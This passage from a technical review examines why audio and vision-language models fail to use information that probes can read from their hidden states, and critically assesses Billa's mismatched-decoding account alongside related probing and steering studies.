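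Qwen2.5-Omni's advantage is also narrow, since whispering and laughter account for two-thirds of its lead over Qwen2-Audio in the table. Pang and colleagues report that Qwen2-Audio did better on VoxParadox, the benchmark in which speakers make false claims about their own voices. It was right 14.9 per cent of the time, compared with 8.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-Omni. Testing the effect of training on speech generation would require training one model twice on the same data, once with that objective and once without it.

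### When the words contradict the voice

Across the 12 models that Pang and colleagues tested on VoxParadox, an average of 15.3 per cent of answers matched the voice and 64.3 per cent matched the false claim. Nine of the ten tasks appear to have four options and the gender task appears to have two, so random guessing would score about 27.5 per cent. The models therefore did worse than guessing, because the words led them to a particular wrong answer.

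The best model, Audio Flamingo 2, was right 30.9 per cent of the time, mainly because it scored 99 per cent on the gender task. It averaged 23.3 per cent on the other nine tasks. Pang and colleagues suggest that its CLAP-based encoder makes it less dependent on the transcript. The two closed models tested, GPT-4o Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash, now have much stronger successors.

The contradiction greatly lowers accuracy. Step-Audio-R1 scored 54.5 per cent on the voice questions in MMSU, an ordinary benchmark of spoken language, but only 17.5 per cent on VoxParadox. To test the effect of the words more directly, Pang and colleagues played the clips backwards, which makes speech unintelligible but keeps its pitch, loudness and timbre. For tasks that depend on order, such as intonation, they reversed the answers too. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the voice and the percentage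 that matched the false claim.

| Model | Voice, normal | Claim, normal | Voice, reversed | Claim, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 17.4 | 68.5 | 38.8 | 28.9 |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | 30.9 | 29.8 | 33.6 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 14.9 | 70.3 | 35.0 | 23.4 |
| Kimi-Audio | 19.0 | 69.6 | 41.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 8.6 | 81.6 | 43.9 | 25.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.7 | 60.5 | 39.9 | 21.0 |

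Only part of this improvement is evidence that the models used the voice. If Audio Flamingo 3 had started to guess once the misleading words were gone, its score would have risen from 17.4 to about 27.5 per cent, so only the remaining 11 points suggest that it used the sound. With 2,000 questions, that is far more than chance variation, but the models still got most answers wrong even without misleading words.

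Probes on Audio Flamingo 3 were much more accurate than the model's answers on most of the ten tasks. In four tasks, the probes could have scored well by learning to reverse the spoken claim, so the gap on those tasks is hard to interpret. This shortcut does not explain the gap on the comparison tasks, where the model's answers were right only 9.5 to 11.5 per cent of the time. Pang and colleagues also found a large gap on many tasks using natural speech from VoxCeleb2.

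### Vision models and their own encoders

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared vision-language models with a direct readout of their encoders. The four models used the same language model, Vicuna, with different encoders. Training did not change the encoders, so the readout and the language model started from the same visual vectors.

Only the depth readout used a trained network; the others needed no training. In the correspondence tasks, one picture has a marked reference point and the other has four lettered points. The readout chose the lettered point whose patch vector had the highest cosine similarity to that of the reference point. For art style, the readout compared the textures in the encoder's output. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the model with a DINOv2 encoder, including its accuracy when the picture was blank.

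| Task | Guessing | Readout | Model's answers | Answers to a blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same part of two objects | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Same point in two views | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Parts with the same function | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Which object is closer | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Matching art style | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Odd object out | 25–33 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

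The picture barely improved the model's answers, and on two tasks the model did better without it. Similar readouts still worked in the adapter and through most of the decoder, so the information had not been lost along the way. The same pattern appeared in InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, whose developers had trained the encoders together with the rest of the model.

Here too, an encoder with better readout did not lead to better answers. DINOv2 had the best readout in five of the six tasks, but the model built on it did not give the best answers in any of them.

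Some of the scores are suspiciously low, at 15 to 17 per cent. A model that always chose A would be right 25 per cent of the time if the correct letters were evenly distributed, so probably either the letters were uneven or some replies named no option. Replies that named no option would widen the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's without showing anything about vision.

Liu and colleagues found a similar gap between the value vectors inside the decoder and the model's answers. On a task of matching art styles, using those vectors to choose the answer would have raised performance by 33.3 per cent. There were few cases in which the vectors pointed to the wrong option but the model answered correctly.

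### An ostrich with three legs

Suppose an edited photograph shows an ostrich with three legs, and a model answers that it has two. The model may have failed to detect the third leg, or it may have detected it and still given the usual number. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used pictures like this to distinguish between the two explanations in the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL and in a LLaVA model.

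Zhou and colleagues' probes take the state at the last position of the prompt and predict a count from one to nine. The probes are nonlinear networks with three layers, so their success shows that the count is recoverable but not that it is linearly readable. Zhou and colleagues trained them on ordinary photographs for which the model had given the correct count and then applied them to the edited pictures, so the training data included no labels for three-legged birds.

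When the Qwen models gave the familiar wrong count, the probes had often favoured the true count earlier in the decoder, before the familiar one became favoured in later layers. In 49.8 per cent of these cases for the smaller model and 62.5 per cent for the larger, the probe gave the true count a probability above one half in at least one intermediate layer where its accuracy on ordinary photographs was over 90 per cent.

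These percentages probably include some chance hits, because a case counts if the probe favours the true number at any one of several layers, and individual curves move up and down considerably. The paper does not report how often the probe favours three legs for an unedited ostrich, which would be a useful baseline.

The 197 matched pairs give better evidence. Each pair has a normal picture and an edited version, with the same question for both. The smaller Qwen model counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same number for the edited picture as for the normal one.

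For each pair and layer, Zhou and colleagues calculated

$$u = s^{\text{edited}} - s^{\text{normal}}, \qquad M = t^{\text{edited}} - t^{\text{normal}}$$

where $s$ is the probe's score for the true count minus its score for the familiar one, and $t$ is the same difference in the model's output scores. If the model uses what the probe detects, pairs with a larger $u$ should also have a larger $M$. In layers 12 to 23, an increase of one standard deviation in $u$ went with an increase of only 0.12 in $M$. In layers 24 to 35, the figure was 0.88.

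*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) also reports that probes can recover the true count early in models that miscount. In ordinary pictures, though, a probe may partly detect how crowded the scene is. The matched pairs largely avoid this problem because the two pictures in each pair differ only in the edited detail.

We should expect a strong link in the last layers, because the model computes its output from the same state that the probe reads there. To test whether the state affects the answer, Zhou and colleagues copied the last prompt state from the run with the edited picture into the run with the normal picture, one layer at a time. The shift towards the true count was 0.07 just before layer 27, 0.22 just after it and 0.30 at the end. Almost all of the jump at layer 27 came from that layer's attention step.

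The final figure equals the full effect of the edit, because replacing the last state determines the output. A shift of 0.30 multiplies the odds of the true count against the familiar one by only about 1.35, so the extra leg hardly affects the answer at any stage. The jump at layer 27 suggests that much of this small effect reaches the last position from other positions at that layer. The count that the probes detected at the last position in earlier layers apparently contributed little.

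Zhou and colleagues also blurred the pictures in twelve benchmarks to test whether correct answers depend on visual detail. On RePOPE, which asks whether an object is present, about half of the answers stayed the same at every level of blur, and 93.3 per cent of those were correct. The model may still have used the original pictures to reach these answers. If it answers "no" whenever it can't detect the object, its correct "no" answers will stay the same as the blur increases.

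### Is the comparison fair?

A trained probe learns the task from labelled examples, while the model has to infer it from a question. Fu and colleagues tested whether this explains the gap they found between the probe's accuracy and the model's. They placed up to ten trainable vectors before the question and fitted them on 1,000 examples. They kept the rest of the model fixed, so it could learn the task without changing how it processes pictures. Accuracy improved only slightly.

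They then fine-tuned the encoder, the adapter or the language model on 5,000 examples, with 16.7 million trainable parameters in each case. Fine-tuning the language model helped most on most tasks, and in the correspondence tasks it then attended more to the marked points. The odd-object task improved less. The visual information was therefore usable, but the original language model had not learned to use it for these questions. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) similarly reports that the slant of textured surfaces was readable in the vision encoder, and that a model that judged slant poorly did reasonably well after training on the task.

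The readouts had another advantage in the correspondence tasks because the researchers supplied the locations of the points, whereas the model first had to find the letters in the pictures. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) removed this advantage by using a probe that read only the last position and so had no information about where to look. Zhang also fitted a small classifier to the four letter probabilities to correct the model's answers for any fixed preference among the letters. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

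| Task | Model's answers (%) | Probe at the last position (%) | Probe minus corrected answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of squiggles | 41 | 64 | +21.3 |
| Same point in two views | 77.0 | 80.4 | +2.6 |
| Same part of two objects | 43.8 | 43.3 | −2.7 |

On the squiggles, a readout given the locations scored 100 per cent, 59 points above the model's own answers. Most of that gap came from giving the readout the locations. Under fairer conditions the gap was 21 points, so the model does contain some information about the answer that is missing from its output.

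In real photographs, this gap nearly vanished. It was also close to zero or negative in InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma 3 12B. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a readout at the marked regions still beat the last-position probe by 16.3 points for parts of objects. The picture positions contained the information needed for the comparison, but the result did not reach the position where the model answers. The large gaps that Fu and colleagues found on such tasks therefore need not mean that the model worked out the answer but failed to give it.

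Vocabulary may matter too, since a model, unlike a probe, has to answer in words. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) argues that the gap between probe and answer accuracy is much larger for things without names. Zhang found almost no such difference. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap was 21.3 points for squiggles and 19.0 for familiar shapes, after the same correction. Having a name made both the probe and the answers more accurate, so the gap barely changed. The vocabulary mismatch is more obvious for speaking styles, where the model has no reason to use the label "enunciated".

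A probe can also succeed at part of a problem that the model has not solved. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) tested whether models could choose the valid subset of a group of items. In the larger problems with pictures, probes could tell whether an item belonged to the solution with an area under the curve of .69 to .73, where .5 is chance, but the area was only .52 to .61 when they predicted whether the model's full answer would be right. The paper does not conclude that the model had found the solution internally. Some items may look more likely to belong, and a probe can learn that even if the model has not combined them correctly.

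### How many errors involve unused information?

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates what share of a model's wrong answers about an object's colour, material or shape could have been right with better use of its hidden states. An average gap does not show this share. The probe uses the logit lens to check whether the right word ranks above its competitors in the patches that contain the object, and a logistic regression combines the scores across layers. The method uses the model's own vocabulary but still needs labelled data and the object's location.

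Among a model's errors, let $\mu$ be the true share in which the hidden states contained enough information for the right answer. Let $M = 1$ if the probe finds that information and $M = 0$ if it does not. Veikherman and colleagues show that

$$1 - \frac{P(M=0)}{P(M_-=0)} \;\le\; \mu \;\le\; \frac{P(M=1)}{P(M_+=1)}$$

where $M_-$ is the probe's result after the researchers make the object harder to see, for example by blurring it, and $M_+$ is the result after they highlight it. The lower bound assumes that the probe fails at least as often when the information is truly absent as it does on the degraded pictures.

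They estimate that 84.4 per cent of errors in LLaVA-1.6 and 70.0 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B involved unused information, with lower bounds of 77.5 and 61.0 per cent. For LLaVA, these figures imply that the probe found evidence in 84.4 per cent of errors with the original pictures and in about 31 per cent with the degraded ones. The lower bound corrects for detections in degraded pictures, as long as the assumption holds.

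*Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) reports similarly high numbers for POPE, another test of whether objects are present. When the models answered wrongly, the middle layers favoured the correct answer in 74.5 per cent of cases for LLaVA, 91.0 per cent for Qwen and 68.5 per cent for InternVL3. The questions have yes-or-no answers, so a readout unrelated to the picture could be right about half the time, which makes the results for LLaVA and InternVL3 much less striking.

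### Changing what the probe reads

To test whether the answers on the squiggles depend on what the probe reads, Zhang removed that part of the last position's state or multiplied it by two or four. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. Larger changes toward a different letter did switch some answers, so the layer had some influence. The probe had apparently found information that was available at the right position but did not affect the answer.

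Some of the information that probes find does affect the model's answer. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) shifted hidden states towards the wrong quarter of the picture and measured how well ten models could still say where an object was. When the models answered without reasoning first, accuracy fell by 8 to 21 percentage points in nine of them. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model dropped from 74.2 to 53.6 per cent. In the tenth, Janus, accuracy changed by no more than 3 points, even though the shift had a strong immediate effect on its next-token predictions.

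Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, asked models which of two objects was closer when apparent size or height in the picture suggested the wrong answer. The models tended to follow the misleading cue, but probes could recover the correct order from the hidden states at the objects' positions. Strengthening the model's own depth signal in those states corrected some of the answers without changing the model's weights. The depth information could therefore influence the answer, but it was normally too weak to override the other cues.

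## Mismatched decoding as an explanation

Gaps between probe results and model answers occur in so many models that they may have a common cause. Billa proposes that training on text gives the decoder a fixed rule for scoring the next token, and that vectors from sound and images are distributed differently from the text vectors it was trained on. On this view, the vectors contain the information, but the scoring rule suits only text. Billa takes the mathematics from communication theory and tests the explanation on the two speech models and three vision models from the probe tables above.

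### A receiver with the wrong scoring rule

*Information-Theoretic Foundations of Mismatched Decoding* (Scarlett, Guillén i Fàbregas and colleagues, 2020) sets out the original problem. A sender encodes a message as a sequence of symbols, and noise alters it on the way. The receiver scores every possible sequence and picks the one with the highest score. If the score is the true probability of the received signal given that sequence, no receiver can do better. In mismatched decoding, the score is fixed and may be wrong, perhaps because nobody knows the noise exactly or because the right rule takes too long to compute.

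In Billa's version, $Z$ is what the decoder receives from a recording or picture, $Y$ is the correct next token and $q(y\mid z)$ is the probability that the decoder gives to token $y$. The prompt is left out of the notation here. Mutual information compares the true probability of the token with and without knowledge of the input:

$$I(Z;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(Y\mid Z)}{p(Y)}\right]$$

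Generalised mutual information (GMI) uses the decoder's own scores instead:

$$\mathrm{GMI} = \sup_{s\ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{q(Y\mid Z)^s}{\mathbb{E}_{Z'}\left[q(Y\mid Z')^s\right]}\right]$$

Here $Z'$ is a random input independent of $Y$. The accessibility gap is $I(Z;Y)$ minus the GMI, and it is zero when $q$ is the true probability. With $s$ fixed at 1, the GMI measures how much more probable the right token is under $q$ given the actual recording than given recordings in general.

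The formula comes from bounding the chance that a random wrong sequence scores at least as high as the right one. For a single symbol, Markov's inequality shows that this chance is at most $\mathbb{E}[q(Y\mid Z')^s]/q(Y\mid Z)^s$, and these ratios multiply over a sequence of $n$ symbols. For long sequences, the product is close to $e^{-n\,\mathrm{GMI}}$ at the best $s$. If there are $e^{nR}$ wrong sequences and $R$ is below the GMI, the chance that any of them scores at least as high as the right one shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

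### Three problems with the borrowed theory

Unlike the standard formula, Billa's published one fixes $s$ at 1 and draws $Z'$ from inputs that have the same target token as $Z$. It then subtracts the logarithm of an average from the average of the logarithms of the same scores, so by Jensen's inequality the result is never above zero. It reaches zero only if the decoder gives the token the same probability for every such input, so a decoder that ignored the recording would get the highest possible value. This is probably a slip, since Billa's description in words matches the standard definition, and the theorem below still holds with $Z'$ independent of the target.

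Billa also calls the GMI the most the decoder can extract. In coding theory, the GMI is a rate that one kind of random code achieves, so it is a lower limit on the highest possible rate. Scarlett and colleagues show that codes in which a given symbol appears equally often in every sequence can achieve a higher rate, known as the LM rate, with the same receiver. Billa's proof mentions these codes but assigns them the GMI.

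The third problem is that a receiver compares possible inputs for a given output, while a language model compares possible words for a given input. Suppose half of a set of recordings are angry and half are calm, and the right answer is always the speaker's tone. A model gives "angry" a probability of 0.2 for the angry recordings and 0.1 for the calm ones, with the rest on "calm". It always answers "calm" and is right half the time. But each word gets a higher probability for the recordings it fits, so as $s$ grows the GMI approaches one bit, which is all the information there is about the tone. The accessibility gap is therefore zero, even though the model's answers are no better than guessing.

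With $s$ fixed at 1, as Billa chose, the GMI in this example is 0.25 bits, which at least indicates a problem. In general, though, Scarlett and colleagues show that multiplying the scores by a factor that depends only on the output does not change which input the receiver picks. Preferences of this kind for particular words can decide what a language model answers. Zhang corrected for a preference among the answer letters before comparing a model with a probe, and the GMI largely fails to detect this sort of error.

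### The bound

Billa's main theorem limits how much the GMI can change when a decoder receives audio or image states instead of text states:

$$\left|\mathrm{GMI}_{\text{modal}} - \mathrm{GMI}_{\text{text}}\right| \le \left(1 + e^{LD}\right) L\; \mathbb{E}\left[W_1\right]$$

$L$ is the decoder's sensitivity, the largest possible change in a token's log-probability when a state moves by one unit. $D$ is the diameter of the region that contains all the states. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that states would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, if every text state lay at 0 on a line, and half the audio states lay at 2 and half at 4, $W_1$ would be 3. The expectation averages this distance over prompts and target tokens.

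The proof treats the two parts of the GMI separately. For one prompt and one target token, let $\ell(z)$ be the log-probability the decoder gives the token.

1. The first part is the average of $\ell$. Moving a state by a distance $d$ changes $\ell$ by at most $Ld$, so moving the whole distribution changes the average by at most $L\,W_1$.
2. The second part is the logarithm of the average of $e^{\ell}$. Moving a state by $d$ changes $e^{\ell}$ by at most $Ld$ times its largest value, so the average changes by at most $L\,W_1$ times that value. The average itself is at least the smallest value of $e^{\ell}$, and the largest is at most $e^{LD}$ times the smallest. The relative change is therefore at most $e^{LD} L\,W_1$, and the logarithm cannot change by more than this.

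Adding the two limits gives the theorem. (Billa's own second step differs slightly but gives the same result.) If $Z'$ is independent of the target, the second step needs the distance between the audio and text distributions pooled over all targets, which is never larger than the average of the distances for individual targets.

The theorem assumes that prompts and target tokens are distributed the same way for text and for audio or images. This assumption fits transcription, where a text-only model could be asked to produce the same sentence. For a question about tone of voice, the corresponding text inputs are harder to identify.

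### Where the bound says nothing

The exponential makes the bound far too loose to limit anything. Billa reports that $LD$ lies between 10 and 150, so the factor in front ranges from about 22,000 to about $10^{65}$. Billa then replaces $D$ with an effective diameter, estimated from the number of directions in which the states mainly vary, which reduces the factor to between 20 and 1,100.

That is still too large for the bound to rule out any possible change. The lowest factor times the lowest value of $L\,W_1$, which is 13.4 for LLaVA, gives a bound of about 280 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). But Billa limits every log-probability to the range from $-\log |V|$ to 0, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. With 32,000 tokens, the GMI with $s=1$ therefore lies between −10.4 and 10.4 nats, so it cannot change by more than about 21 nats.

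The published measurements are also inconsistent with each other. If two distributions lie in a region of diameter $D$, no state has to move further than $D$, so $W_1$ cannot exceed $D$. However, the published $W_1$ is larger than $D$ in four of the five models.

| Model | Sensitivity $L$ | Distance $W_1$ | Diameter $D$ | $L\,W_1$ | Change in probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox | 9.08 | 17.8 | 10.3 | 162 | −8% |
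| Prismatic, SigLIP | 1.12 | 47.9 | 16.2 | 53.7 | +2% |
| Prismatic, DINOv2 | 0.40 | 50.4 | 35.7 | 20.2 | 0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.49 | 38.9 | 122.2 | 19.1 | −39% |
| LLaVA | 0.29 | 46.3 | 28.5 | 13.4 | +5% |

Either $D$ covers only the audio or image states, or Billa measured it at a different layer from $W_1$, which comes from layer 16. A diameter that covered both distributions would be at least as large as $W_1$, so the exponent for Ultravox would be at least 162. The effective diameters are also too small, since they put $LD$ between 3 and 7, below the smallest value of $L\,W_1$.

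The theorem also requires the decoder's maximum sensitivity, but the products in the table use the average over 1,000 samples. For Ultravox, the average is 9.08 and the 95th percentile is 14.58. Using the 95th percentile would raise the product to about 260.

### Does the product predict the losses?

Billa describes the bound as structural rather than tight, claiming that $L\,W_1$ governs how much information a model loses and correctly predicts which models lose the most. To test this, the last column of the table shows the relative change in probe accuracy from the adapter to the last layer, for LibriSpeech speakers in the speech models and object categories in the vision models. The probes use the same recordings and pictures that Billa used to measure $W_1$.

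In Billa's results, Qwen2-Audio loses 39 per cent for speakers, with a product of only 19.1, and Ultravox loses 8 per cent. But Billa writes that Ultravox has the largest product, 162, and the most dramatic loss, 39 per cent for speakers. The paper's two versions use different symbols for some quantities, but both contain the same figures and describe Ultravox as the model that degrades most.

Once the loss is assigned to the right model, little of the ranking remains. The rank correlation between the product and the loss across the five models is 0.3, which could easily be chance. Measuring the loss from the encoder's output, so that it includes what Ultravox loses at its adapter, doesn't change the order of the speech models. Speaker accuracy on LibriSpeech then falls by 23 per cent in Ultravox and 40 per cent in Qwen2-Audio. On CREMA-D the two models lose about the same share after the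 adapter, but Billa gives no distance for those recordings.

Billa acknowledges two other failures. The Prismatic model with SigLIP has a larger product than the one with DINOv2, yet its attributes hold up better. Billa attributes this to a decoder that responds more to text-like input. That may be so, but if high sensitivity can mean either more loss or more benefit, the product can't be used to predict either one. Billa also expected the attributes that depend most on non-text directions to fade most. The rank correlation was −0.40 with a p-value of 0.60. These figures correspond to only four data points, so the test could hardly have confirmed the prediction.

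Even a perfect ranking would be weak support, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the change in the GMI. A large product allows a large change but doesn't require one, and the GMI could also rise. The theorem is also about predicting the next token, which a probe for speaker identity doesn't measure.

Billa uses a second theorem to explain why probes succeed where the decoder fails. For a linear probe, the upper limit on the loss is $L_h W_1$, where $L_h$ is the probe's sensitivity. This limit has no exponential factor, and $L_h$ is about 30 times smaller than the decoder's sensitivity. However, both the probe's and the decoder's limits may be far above the real losses. The theorem also applies to a probe trained on text states and then used on audio states, whereas Billa trained the probes on the audio and image states themselves. Those probes faced no mismatch, which is a simpler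 explanation for their success.

### Sorting directions by how much text varies along them

To find where the mismatch lies, Billa takes the vectors at the adapter's output and computes their principal directions, starting with the one along which they vary most. Each direction $u_k$ gets an alignment score

$$\rho_k = \frac{u_k^\top \Sigma_T\, u_k}{\lambda_k}$$

where $\Sigma_T$ is the covariance matrix of the text vectors and $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the audio or image vectors along $u_k$. The score is therefore the variance of text along a direction divided by the variance of sound or images. Billa calls directions with a score below 0.5 modality-specific and the rest text-aligned. The last two columns below cover the 100 directions with the most variance.

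| Model | Score of the largest direction | Modality-specific directions | Their share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox | 0.001 | 11 | 63.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.010 | 5 | 97.6% |
| LLaVA (CLIP) | 0.013 | 9 | 71.9% |
| Prismatic, DINOv2 | 0.034 | 53 | 71.0% |
| Prismatic, SigLIP | 0.827 | 14 | 24.6% |

Billa stresses that only the SigLIP model's largest direction is text-aligned and attributes this to SigLIP's training on captions. But CLIP, the image encoder in LLaVA, was also trained on captions, and LLaVA's largest direction scores only 0.013. The contrast is therefore based on one model.

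The score also favours this result by construction, because it divides the variance of the text vectors by that of the audio or image vectors. Suppose text has a variance of 2 along each of three directions, and audio has variances of 100, 10 and 1. The scores are 0.02, 0.2 and 2, so the two directions along which audio varies most count as modality-specific, although text varies equally along all three. Billa finds that nearly all of the thousands of lower-variance directions are text-aligned, as the formula would produce if text variance were spread fairly evenly. Doubling the length of every audio vector would divide all the scores by four. A low score means that audio varies much more than text along a direction, but text may still vary there.

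One of Billa's measurements conflicts with the idea that a text-trained decoder responds only to text-like directions. The gradient of the decoder's score was about as large along modality-specific directions as along text-aligned ones (a ratio of 0.94), so a small push in either kind of direction changes the prediction by a similar amount. Billa suggests instead that the decoder responds to both kinds but has learned to use only the text-aligned ones well, a more modest claim that fits the evidence better.

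Inside Ultravox's decoder, variance grows about 150-fold along text-aligned directions but stays flat along other directions. The modality-specific share of the variance falls from 63.6 per cent at the adapter to less than 1 per cent at the last layer. Billa describes the modality-specific information as drowned out but not destroyed. A penalised probe could therefore lose accuracy even if the decoder had erased nothing, as with a linear adapter.

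### Removing the modality-specific directions

Billa's most direct experiment removes these directions from the adapter's output and measures the loss on the text that the model should produce. For a set $K$ of directions, each vector becomes

$$z' = z - \sum_{k\in K} (u_k^\top z)\, u_k$$

If the decoder relied on the removed information to predict the text, the loss should rise. In the Prismatic model with DINOv2, the loss fell by 11.1 per cent. In Qwen2-Audio, removing 97.6 per cent of the variance lowered it by 0.1 per cent.

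The control for the Prismatic model weakens the first result, because removing random directions also improved the loss, by 5.1 per cent. Nearly half of the improvement doesn't depend on which directions are removed, and the part specific to Billa's choice is about 6 percentage points. If the control removed the same number of directions, 53 out of 4,096, it would have taken out only about 1.3 per cent of the variance on average. A 5.1 per cent improvement from such a small change suggests that the model was underperforming on this measure for some unrelated reason.

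The 97.6 per cent of variance removed from Qwen2-Audio lies in just five directions, so the decoder still has the other 4,091. Neural networks often have a few directions with very large values that differ little in meaning from one input to the next, so variance is a poor guide to how much information a direction carries. The experiment shows that those five directions hardly matter for the text that Billa scored.

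A lower text loss shows that the removed directions, taken together, did not help the model predict that particular text. It doesn't show that the model doesn't use the speaker's emotion or the number of objects in a picture. A transcript is the same whether the speaker is angry or calm, so removing the anger could make transcription slightly easier even in a model that names emotions well when asked. The lower loss also doesn't show that the removed directions contain any information about emotion. In the Prismatic model the loss changed by 11.1 per cent, so the decoder's output clearly depended on those directions.

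Two additions would make the experiment much more informative. A probe trained on the vectors after removal would show whether the attribute was in the removed directions. Asking the model about the attribute before and after removal would show whether its answers depend on those directions. Billa's fine-tuning experiment with emotion is closer to such a test because it changes only the decoder. After fine-tuning, the model names emotions far more often.

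### Turning the decoder itself into a probe

A more practical way to find out what a decoder can read is to derive the probe from the decoder. de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, do this for vision-language models. They fix a question, such as which word best describes the colour of an object, and approximate the decoder's response to the picture by a linear function. The score for a word $t$ is

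$$z_t = w_t^\top J_\pi\left(\hat v - \hat v_0\right)$$

where $\hat v$ is the average of the adapted vectors over the object's patches and $\hat v_0$ is the mean of these averages over the pictures used to build the probe. The matrix $J_\pi$ contains derivatives, which describe how the state at the last position changes when $\hat v$ changes slightly, given the question $\pi$. The vector $w_t$ is the word's row in the output matrix, as in the logit lens, and $J_\pi$ adds a linear summary of what the decoder would do to the vectors first.

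Building the probe requires pictures and the outlines of objects, but in principle no labels for the attribute. The researchers compute $J_\pi$ for each picture and average the results. They leave out the constant term of the linear approximation because it favours common words so strongly that it makes "gray" 49 times as likely as "silver" regardless of the picture. Without this term, however, the probe sometimes outputs the object's name instead of its colour, or an answer in Chinese. For open questions, they therefore use the constant term only to shortlist 200 plausible answers, or 5,000 for object names.

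The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-4B, in per cent, with 16 pictures per concept for both probes. The first row is an average over 570 yes-or-no questions, and the questions in the other rows have four possible answers. Agreement is how often a probe gives the same answer as the model, right or wrong. The baseline always gives the model's most common answer.

| Question | Accuracy: trained probe | Accuracy: Decoder-as-a-Probe | Accuracy: model | Agreement: trained probe | Agreement: Decoder-as-a-Probe | Agreement: baseline |
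|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any attribute (yes or no) | 69.6 | 73.7 | 83.0 | 68.2 | 76.0 | 58.6 |
| Colour | 55.0 | 72.5 | 90.0 | 54.5 | 73.8 | 25.9 |
| Material | 63.6 | 78.9 | 89.5 | 64.8 | 82.2 | 37.5 |
| Shape | 51.9 | 65.5 | 74.2 | 48.9 | 73.4 | 45.9 |
| Activity | 80.3 | 84.9 | 90.2 | 80.2 | 87.9 | 46.7 |
| Object name | 86.8 | 78.7 | 82.3 | 81.5 | 75.0 | 62.6 |

With so few pictures, a trained probe mostly picks up the identity of the object, which dominates the visual vectors. It does best on object names, where it beats the model. On the other questions the model does better than either probe. For colour, the trained probe scores 55.0 per cent and a linear reader taken from the decoder's own derivatives scores 72.5, so colour is easier to read linearly than the trained probe's score suggests.

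de Senneville and colleagues argue that their probe should match the model's perception rather than beat it, and that the model's accuracy limits it. The second claim doesn't hold in general. In Idefics3-8B, the probe named objects correctly 68.0 per cent of the time and the model 65.3 per cent. A linear approximation can drop some of a model's mistakes along with some of its skill. Nor is it always the most faithful probe, since on object names in Qwen3-VL-4B the trained probe agrees with the model more often.

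Agreement is also much lower when the probe can choose from the whole list of plausible words. For the four attribute types, the probe then predicts the model's exact next token only about a third of the time, though some misses are close, such as "vehicle" for "car". On the yes-or-no questions in InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral 3 8B, the probe agrees with the model slightly less often than the baseline does.

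Changing the picture's vectors gives stronger evidence that the decoder uses these directions. To make a model call a yellow object pink, the researchers added a multiple of $J_\pi^\top(w_{\text{pink}} - w_{\text{yellow}})$ to the vectors at the object's patches. When the added vector was as long as the average object vector, the model named the target colour 83.5 per cent of the time. With directions from a trained probe, it did so 57.0 per cent of the time, even with 256 pictures per colour instead of 16.

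Derivatives point in the direction that changes the answer fastest for small steps, so some advantage is guaranteed there. The results show that the advantage also holds for large steps and when the wording changes. Directions derived from English questions worked 83.0 per cent of the time when the researchers asked about colour in Chinese. The derivative directions also had smaller side effects. In the yes-or-no tests, with each method strong enough to succeed 40 per cent of the time, they changed the object's name in 4.7 per cent of cases, compared with 16.8 per cent for the trained probe.

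The method also shows that the information a decoder uses depends on the question. When the researchers built the probes from the same 64 objects and changed only the question, a matrix derived from one kind of question still worked for the others, but usually less well. Qwen3-VL-4B treated "What state is this in?" as a question about geography, so the resulting probe tested for California and Texas. This matters for Billa's account because a scoring rule with fixed weights can still respond to different directions under different prompts. Measurements taken while a model describes a recording may not apply when someone asks it about the speaker's tone.

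The two approaches could be combined. If Billa is right, the matrix for a question about tone of voice should give little weight to the directions with low alignment scores, and a trained probe should detect the tone mainly in those directions. So far, de Senneville and colleagues have applied their method only to pictures.

It would also miss anything that the decoder uses nonlinearly or takes from a small part of the object. Qwen3-VL-4B was right 95.1 per cent of the time about whether a person was laughing, but the best linear probe reached only 65.9 per cent. For pale blue, the scores were 93.5 and 65.2 per cent. A laugh occupies only a few patches of a person, so averaging over the whole person may dilute it, but the decoder can attend to those patches separately. In such cases the model extracts more information than any linear probe on the averaged vectors, including one built from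 the model's own derivatives.

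## Training changes that make the information usable

When a probe can detect a tone of voice that the model fails to name, researchers can retrain one part of the model, keep the rest fixed and see whether the answers improve. If they improve after training only the decoder, the adapter's output must already have contained the information. If they improve after training only the encoder, the decoder must already have been able to respond to tone in some form. A failure is harder to interpret because the training method may be the cause.

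### Emotion training in Ultravox

Billa trained only Ultravox's decoder, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

$A$ reduces the layer's input to $r$ numbers, $B$ expands them to the output width, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16.8 million numbers. With $r = 16$, as in Billa's experiment, $A$ and $B$ together have 131,072, less than 1 per cent of that. Billa applied the corrections to the attention matrices, which control what each position copies from the others.

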